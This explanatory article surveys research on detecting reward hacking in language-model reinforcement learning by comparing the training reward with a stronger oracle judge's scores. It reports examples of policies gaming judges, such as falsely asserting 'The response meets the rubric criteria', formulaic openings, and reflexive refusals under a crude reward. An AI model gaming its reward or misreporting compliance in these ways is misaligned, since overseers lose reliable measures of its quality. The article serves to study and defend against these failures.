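# Detecting reward hacking during training by comparing the training reward with a stronger judge's scores

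## Why a rising training reward needs a second score

Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, an automatic procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is an imperfect measure of an answer's quality, so a model can learn to score higher without answering any better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

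Developers can detect reward hacking during training by having a second, stronger judge score a sample of the model's answers at regular intervals, then comparing those scores with the training reward. If both rise, training is probably working, but if the training reward rises while the judge's scores stall or fall, the model has probably found a weakness in the training reward.

### The training loop

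Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing answers to prompts. For a language model the rule is probabilistic, so one prompt can yield different answers. In each training step, the program draws a batch of prompts and samples several answers to each from the current policy. A scoring procedure gives every answer a number, the *training reward*. An update then changes the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards become less probable, and the next step uses the updated policy. The program periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*.

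Many recent runs use an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rates an answer only against the other answers to the same prompt. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rubric Dropout*, the program takes each answer's reward $R_i$, subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

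Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean (0.4) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.14) gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update pushes the policy towards the last answer and away from the first, regardless of why the last answer earned 0.6.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a fixed rule. Summarisation researchers, for example, have long used ROUGE, a formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written reference. ROUGE is easy to compute but crude. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that human approval peaked sooner, and at a lower level, when they optimised for ROUGE than when they optimised for a reward learned from human choices.

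That second kind of reward comes from a learned reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. For a prompt $x$, the network's training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ (here the logistic function, not a standard deviation) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows. Afterwards the network can score answers that no person has ever read, which is the whole point of it and also the danger.

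For code and mathematics, developers can use a test suite: the program runs the model's code against unit tests, or compares its final answer with the known one. Medicine, scientific explanation and most advice offer no such test. There, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A language model reads the answer and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. This judge is the *training verifier*. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

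$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

with $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ equal to 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 earns 0.7.

Test suites check only the final result, even though they look like the safest reward because writing style doesn't affect them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that guesses the right answer and makes up the reasoning earns the same reward as one that worked the answer out. They argue that every kind of training reward has this weakness, because each reduces a many-sided objective to a single number, so answers of very different quality can get the same score.

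### Reward hacking, and why the training reward hides it

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting its errors or omissions while real quality stays flat or falls. An error is credit for something the answer does not contain. An omission is a fault the reward never penalises, such as padding when the rubric only lists points to include.

A judge can score a description of a derivation above an attempt to write one, as happened in *OPD Before RL*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026). They trained small open-weight models on science questions, with the language model Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution (the formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states) under a constraint on spacing. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, one model only described a derivation. It wrote that a combinatorial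 count came first, then the partition function and then the final distribution, that the answer ran to at least 7,000 words, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000, full marks. A second model, prepared differently before the same kind of reinforcement learning, wrote out the sum and the restriction on it, and got 0.648.

The first model often wrote answers like this one. A search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers at that step, compared with 1.7% of the second model's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its original score had come from such claims. The second model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Even 0.404 may be too high, because the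 phrase search would miss any tricks the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

Such a habit spreads through the training loop. An answer that happens to use the trick outscores the others in its group, so the update makes the trick more common in the next batch. Yang and colleagues add that rubrics often repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can get credit for those criteria on all of these prompts, whatever the rest of the answer contains. The criteria never change during the run, so the trick keeps earning reward.

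None of this is visible in the training reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ grows while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ does not. The training log records only $J$, in which the judge's errors count as successes, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 looks the same whether the model got better at deriving answers or at claiming to have derived them.

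Scoring the model on new prompts with the same judge is unlikely to expose reward hacking, because a trick that earns high scores on the training prompts will most likely earn them on new ones too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked four runs on medical and science questions, two with a weak training verifier and two with a strong one. They used prompts from a separate test set, and the weak verifier's scores still rose sharply. In all four runs, the training verifier's score reached its maximum at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it. But in the two weak-verifier runs, a panel of stronger judges gave its highest scores to a checkpoint from the middle of training, when the training reward alone gave no reason to stop.

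### Adding a second judge

The remedy is to score the same answers with a judge that isn't used in training. This judge is the *oracle*, and researchers call its score the gold or reference score. Despite its name, an oracle can be wrong, but it is a better reference than the training reward. The method has five steps.

1. Choose a sample of prompts before the run starts and keep it fixed. This is the *monitoring set*. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts for each subject.
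2. At every checkpoint, have the policy answer all of these prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues did so every 25 training steps, Yang and colleagues every 20.
3. Score every answer twice, once with the training reward and once with the oracle.
4. Average each set of scores, and plot both averages against the training step.
5. Act on the gap. If it keeps widening, read the answers behind it, and then decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the reward.

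The *reward gap* at step $t$ is the mean difference between the two scores over the $N$ answers, once both are on a common scale:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R_{\text{train},i} - R_{\text{oracle},i}\big)$$

Both judges need to score the same answers, because otherwise some of the difference between their scores would come from random sampling. Mahmoud and colleagues also gave both judges the same rubrics and the same formula for adding up the criteria, so any gap had to come from how the judges applied the criteria. However, because the stronger judge uses the same rubrics, its scores also leave out whatever the rubrics omit.

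The main obstacle to training on the oracle's scores, even though it is the better judge, is the number of answers it would have to score. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 prompts five times with 16 answers per prompt, so the training verifier had to score about a million answers. The panel scored 300 at each checkpoint, or about 6,000 over a run of 475 steps. A judge that is too expensive to score every training answer can be affordable for checkpoints alone. Yang and colleagues give this reason for keeping their oracle, which costs 20 times as much as their training judge, out of the training loop.

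Besides the expense, a problem with using the stronger judge as the training reward is that the policy would learn to exploit it, and it could no longer serve as an outside check. A stronger judge does make a better reward, but not a perfect one. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a much more accurate verifier, wrong credits fell steeply but did not disappear. Even a run with a good training reward therefore needs a second score from a separate source.

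### Where the comparison comes from

The idea predates rubric judges, and at first people served as the oracle. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, and wanted to know how far they could optimise against it before its scores became useless. They controlled the amount of optimisation using *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy, divides each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. At 10, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model.

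Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point. The researchers varied $\beta$ to get policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimised, and asked human labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

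Light optimisation made the summaries better. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimisation, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, a policy at a KL divergence of 250 produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The experiment showed that optimising too hard against a reward model can make summaries worse, but it compared separately trained policies rather than checkpoints of a single run.

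Two years later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) came much closer to the present method. In their view, the rigorous test was to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy taken throughout training. They ran one such study but found it too slow and expensive to do routinely. Instead, they split their human comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half. One model supplied the reward, while the other only scored the policy during training, much as a test set is used to detect overfitting. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the reward scored the policy higher than the other did.

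Unlike a modern oracle, the second judge used by Bai and colleagues did not have to be stronger than the first. It was useful because it had learned from different data. Comparing the two scores could expose quirks learned from only one half of the data, but not mistakes common to both halves, and Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive for that reason. For instance, their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Both models would probably have learned this preference, so the two scores would have kept rising together.

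Human raters remained the better reference, but they were too expensive to use for charting the divergence in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a fixed, larger reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

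## How the two curves part as training continues

### The gold model and its two formulas

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then supplied the training reward for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

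They raised the training reward by two methods. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. The other, *best-of-n selection*, involves no training: a program draws $n$ answers to a prompt from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest training reward. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the starting model depends on $n$ alone (all logarithms here are natural):

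$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

As their measure of how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero. The oracle score then followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

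$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The coefficient $a$ determines the early rise and $b$ determines the downward pull. Their values differ between the two methods.

Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n selection the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \quad\text{with a score of } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

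(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the highest score, but it is the distance at which the highest score occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. It reaches zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$, which puts the peak at

$$d = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \quad\text{with a score of } b\,d$$

With the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the exponent is 2.33, so the peak is at a distance of about 10.3, or a KL divergence of about 106. The table shows this curve on both sides of the peak. It also includes an invented training reward that rises by 1 for each unit of $d$, because Gao and colleagues found that the training reward grew roughly linearly with $d$.

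| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Training reward (invented) | Oracle score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The gap between the two curves is already wide at a distance of 5, while the oracle score is still rising. It keeps widening through and after the oracle score's peak, so its size alone isn't enough to locate the peak.

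The top of the curve is also rather flat. Whatever the coefficients are, the reinforcement learning formula gives 85% of the best score at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance, so stopping too early lowers the score less than stopping too late.

Predicting the peak in advance is harder, because its position depends strongly on $b$. Raising $b$ from 0.3 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 to 41. If someone fits the formula to the first few checkpoints and extrapolates, a small fitting error can lead to a large error about when to stop.

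The formulas use the distance $d$, whereas a developer watching a run usually plots scores against training steps. In these experiments, KL divergence without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps and the two plots should have a similar shape. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, though, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement.

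Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They don't claim that the reinforcement learning formula predicted results in advance. That formula also can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the training reward, so their work predicts the oracle score but not the gap between the two.

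### Why the gap opens, and what moves the peak

Some gap would appear even if the reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the training reward equals the oracle score plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing answers with a high training reward then favours answers whose error happened to be large and positive. On average, the oracle score gains only this fraction of what the training reward gains:

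$$\frac{\text{Var(oracle score)}}{\text{Var(oracle score)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, the oracle score rises half as fast as the training reward. The gap keeps widening, but the oracle score never falls. The gap can therefore grow while the policy is still improving.

A fall must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues expect that it comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was always the better one in that data, the reward model learns to favour length. It will still do so when the policy writes answers far longer than any in the data, even if the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues link the noise to the coefficient $a$ and the unfamiliar answers mainly to $b$. They also warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward, which their own models were too weak to do, might break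 these trends altogether.

Larger reward models gave later and higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same across all sizes while $b$ fell as the reward model grew, and by the peak formula, a modest fall in $b$ delays the peak a long way. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

A KL penalty, the standard precaution, did not improve the oracle score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy settle closer to that model, which amounts to stopping early, and it left a larger gap between the training reward and the oracle score. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

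These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by training reward was "A sponge", with a gold model score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its training reward was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold model score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had the highest gold model score of the three, 0.55, although most people would say the sponge was right. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people actually want.

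### Later tests of the formulas

Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL control. Their oracle score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

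The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs with loose KL control peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The formula of Gao and colleagues had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as theirs. These results support the rise and fall in win rate but don't settle whether the formula should include the logarithm.

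Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the largest achievable gain in oracle score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

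While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$, and so in proportion to $d$, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain, because the reward model doesn't contain enough information to improve the policy further. Aouad and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which the true scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. Because the gain only levels off in this case, the proof doesn't by itself explain why the oracle score falls.

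They then tested the part about data by varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle and smaller models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as training rewards. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak oracle score, against 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. When they added noise to the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model's results slightly better. For the two larger models with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

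Whichever logarithmic form is right, growth is very slow. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%, so collecting ten times as much preference data lets optimization go only slightly further before the peak. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, so the rule still needs a test on real training runs.

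### Rubric rewards with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics and more recent judges in their four medical and science runs. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. In each subject, the weak training verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings the same. The oracle was a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

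The weak verifier's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose more slowly and then levelled off. The table shows the panel's scores for the two weak-verifier runs. Its last two columns show the results of both medical runs on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues used 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

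| Step | Panel: medical, weak verifier | Panel: science, weak verifier | HealthBench: weak verifier | HealthBench: strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.339 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.343 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
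| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In the medical run, the panel's score rose by 0.133 in the first 250 steps, then lost about a seventh of that gain by step 450. In the science run, it stayed level from about step 200. The late medical decline is small and based on 300 prompts, so chance may account for some of it.

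HealthBench scores provide some independent evidence of that decline. In the run trained with the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell for most of the remaining steps. The paper's text puts the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in its table give 19%. With the strong verifier, the score kept rising until step 350 and then levelled off. Both runs started from the same model, and by step 450 the score had risen by 0.102 with the strong verifier and 0.063 with the weak one.

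Even so, the policy trained with the weak verifier finished well above its starting point, on HealthBench and in the panel's scores. The run produced both real improvement and reward hacking, and the improvement outweighed the hacking for about the first 200 steps.

A breakdown by criterion shows how the training reward could keep rising after that. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training verifier were ones that all three panel judges found unmet in the answer. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% by the end of the medical run, and from 63% to 75% in science. These figures are conservative, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if the panel was unanimous.

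Under the strong verifier, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together throughout these runs, even though 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science were wrong. These shares showed no upward trend. The strong verifier still doesn't guarantee a better model, since judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the starting model.

The kinds of mistakes the verifiers made hardly changed during training. Language models sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in the other 29% it accepted a loosely related point in place of the required one. These proportions were similar early and late in training and for both verifiers, although the weak one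 made about seven times as many mistakes. The weak-verifier policies seem to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more.

### A judge's score that falls from the start

A poor enough reward can make a policy worse from the outset. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The oracle was a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. It also received a reference answer and a label for whether the request was risky, which a deployed model would not have. It scored the policy's answer out of 10, along with the answer the same model had given before reinforcement learning.

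The simplest training reward, called outcome-only, checked the answer for refusal phrases and ignored almost everything else in it. The policy gained 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. On average, the policy therefore scores higher by refusing whenever the chance that a request is risky is above one in three. If it answers a harmless request, a vague reply earns about as much as a good one.

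For the 2-billion-parameter model, the training reward rose steadily while the judge's scores fell steadily. On 320 clear-cut test prompts, its answers were on average 0.98 points worse than before reinforcement learning, and the judge classified 42.6% of them as reward hacking. In several settings, reward hacking was even more common among answers whose training reward had gone up. This suggests that the hacking came from reinforcement learning rather than from a weakness the model already had.

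Yao and colleagues then tried two more informative rewards. The answer-aware reward gave points for using the same words as the reference answer. The evidence-aware reward did the same and also gave points for mentioning objects in the image, based on a list of keywords. The table gives the share of answers on the clear-cut prompts that the judge classed as reward hacking.

| Policy size (parameters) | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | Evidence-aware reward (keywords) |
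|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less. With the outcome-only reward, however, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning, and scores fell by 0.64 points on average.

The answer-aware reward turned the average change in oracle score positive at every model size, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points, but between 26% and 42% of individual answers still got worse. The average oracle score can therefore rise slightly even when many answers get worse. The gains followed no pattern by model size (the largest was at 4 billion parameters and the smallest at 8 billion), so the exact values probably mean little.

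Adding keyword checks made results slightly worse. At 2 billion parameters, the difference of 2.2 percentage points is only about seven answers out of 320, which could easily be chance. But results got worse at all four model sizes, which makes sense because a policy can name objects in a picture without using them to answer the question.

In a separate experiment on questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a large model's judgement, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps if the verifier is reliable. However, the task changed along with the verifier, which weakens the comparison. The same 235-billion-parameter model also supplied part of the training reward and judged the result, so it was no longer an independent oracle.

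The chart questions also provide a milder example. When the reward checked only the format of an answer, the training reward grew to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy grew to just 1.1 times its own.

The training algorithm can affect how readily a policy exploits such a reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted 1 point for most other answers. The judge classed 48% to 53% of answers as hacking with GRPO, depending on model size, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO was the quickest to reach a high training reward, so a fast rise in that reward did not mean less hacking.

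### Benchmarks that rise and then fall

The policies in these experiments were mostly small or several years old. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a newer 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in two runs of 200 steps each. In one run, the model wrote replies to patients in mental-health counselling, and the reward model had been trained on psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on readers' preferences.

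Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks in place of an oracle. The reward model's score rose throughout both runs, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, fell from 3.69 to 3.37 by step 200, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing fell from 58.9 to 54.8. These differences somewhat overstate the decline, because a peak is the highest of several noisy readings. But the averages over the last 50 steps, 3.39 and 56.0, were also well below the peaks, and MindEval fell by a similar amount with a different model as the judge.

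Benchmarks have their own prompts, so the two scores in these runs come from different answers. Some of the divergence could therefore reflect a difference between the tasks, which makes the comparison looser than a reward gap on a monitoring set. But that difference would not easily explain why the benchmark scores rose first and fell later.

The answers suggest what went wrong. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the other run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. In counselling, the damage was mostly to style. The MindEval score for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A judge that reads answers one at a time could miss this kind of failure, because opening with "Okay"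 doesn't make any single reply bad.

Baldo and colleagues next tried to repair the counselling reward model. To the original training set of about 30,000 pairs of answers, they added about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits the policy picked up were new.

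A different remedy worked better. During training, a language model looked for new habits in the policy's answers and wrote penalties for them, which the program subtracted from the reward. Late in the story-writing run, the policy with penalties scored lower on the reward model than the one without (10.93 against 12.19) but higher on the benchmark (60.8 against 56.0), so choosing between them by reward-model score would have selected the worse policy.

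### What the runs share

Whenever the curves parted in these runs, the training reward kept rising after the independent score had stopped improving, but the timing varied. The score stopped improving roughly halfway through 475 steps in the weak-verifier runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, and within 200 steps in the runs of Baldo and colleagues. Under the outcome-only reward of Yao and colleagues, the judge's score never improved at all. The number of safe steps in one run therefore doesn't predict the number in the next, even with the same policy and prompts, since changing only the verifier moved the peak on HealthBench from step 200 to step 350.

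In most of these experiments, a better training reward delayed the gap between the curves or made it smaller. However, accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons only partly measures how good a reward is, as the retrained counselling reward model showed, because the policy soon writes answers that the test set doesn't contain.

The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the oracle score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but the share of new credits that were wrong still rose about 25 percentage points, as it had with 7 billion. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, however, the hacking rate under the outcome-only reward more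 than halved between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues counted bad answers, which a larger model may write less often for reasons unrelated to the reward, while Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of new credits that were wrong. Neither result is a reason to skip the check when the policy is large.

The general shape of the curves is more reliable than the exact figures. Mahmoud and colleagues had the budget for only one run per setting. Their error estimates cover variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the random seed used in training, so a second run could have peaked 50 steps earlier or later. Yao and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used. The main reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere is that separate teams found it with different policies, rewards and tasks.

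## Choosing an oracle and testing it before the run

The oracle determines which faults a reward gap can expose. If it makes the same mistakes as the training reward, both scores rise together even as the answers get worse. A gap can also open in a run without reward hacking if the oracle makes mistakes that the training reward doesn't. Developers need to choose an oracle with the training reward in mind and test it against human labels before the run starts.

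### More capable or better informed

An oracle can be stronger than the training reward because it judges the same answer better or has information the training reward lacks.

The simplest way to get a more capable judge is to use a larger language model. It can grade anything the training judge can grade, often with the same prompt. Yao and colleagues chose a larger model over human annotators because they had thousands of samples from hundreds of checkpoints to score. A panel of large models from different developers costs more, but the result depends less on the quirks of any one model.

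Giving an oracle extra information can help more than making it more capable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that were language models and were not given the correct answers. One problem asked how many pictures three children had drawn. The policy correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31, and the most accurate of Wang's judges accepted the solution. A short program that compares 31 with the stored answer, 41, catches the error however fluent the working is.

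Hidden tests serve the same purpose for software agents. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate desktop applications, with a model judge supplying the reward. The fixed rules of the OSWorld benchmark also scored every attempt. With one judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With another judge, it rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points respectively. Rules like these must stay out of the reward, and they exist only for tasks with a checkable result.

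A reward model trained on separate human comparisons, as Bai and colleagues tried, is fast and suits matters of taste, but it can become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge model and training method. Judges retrained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better. A policy also changes as it trains, so a judge trained on its early answers may lose accuracy in the same way.

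If a task has known answers or hidden tests, those are the natural first choice of oracle. Otherwise, the practical choice is usually a large model or a panel that has been checked against expert labels. Human experts are the best reference for open-ended answers, but few projects can have them grade every checkpoint, so their time is better spent testing candidate oracles and labelling an occasional batch during the run.

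### Independence

An oracle is useful only where it rejects answers that the training judge wrongly accepts. A larger model from the training judge's family is therefore a risky choice, because the two have probably learned from similar data and the same answers may fool both.

Choosing another developer's model does not guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of $n$, with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, is

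$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

For these three judges it comes to 1.4. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise it above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 1.8.

Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), but much less correlated between frontier judges and small open-weight judges (0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different developers, because the small judges were much less accurate. Among the small judges, errors were more correlated within a model family than across families on one dataset but not on another, so family is only a rough guide to which judges share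 errors.

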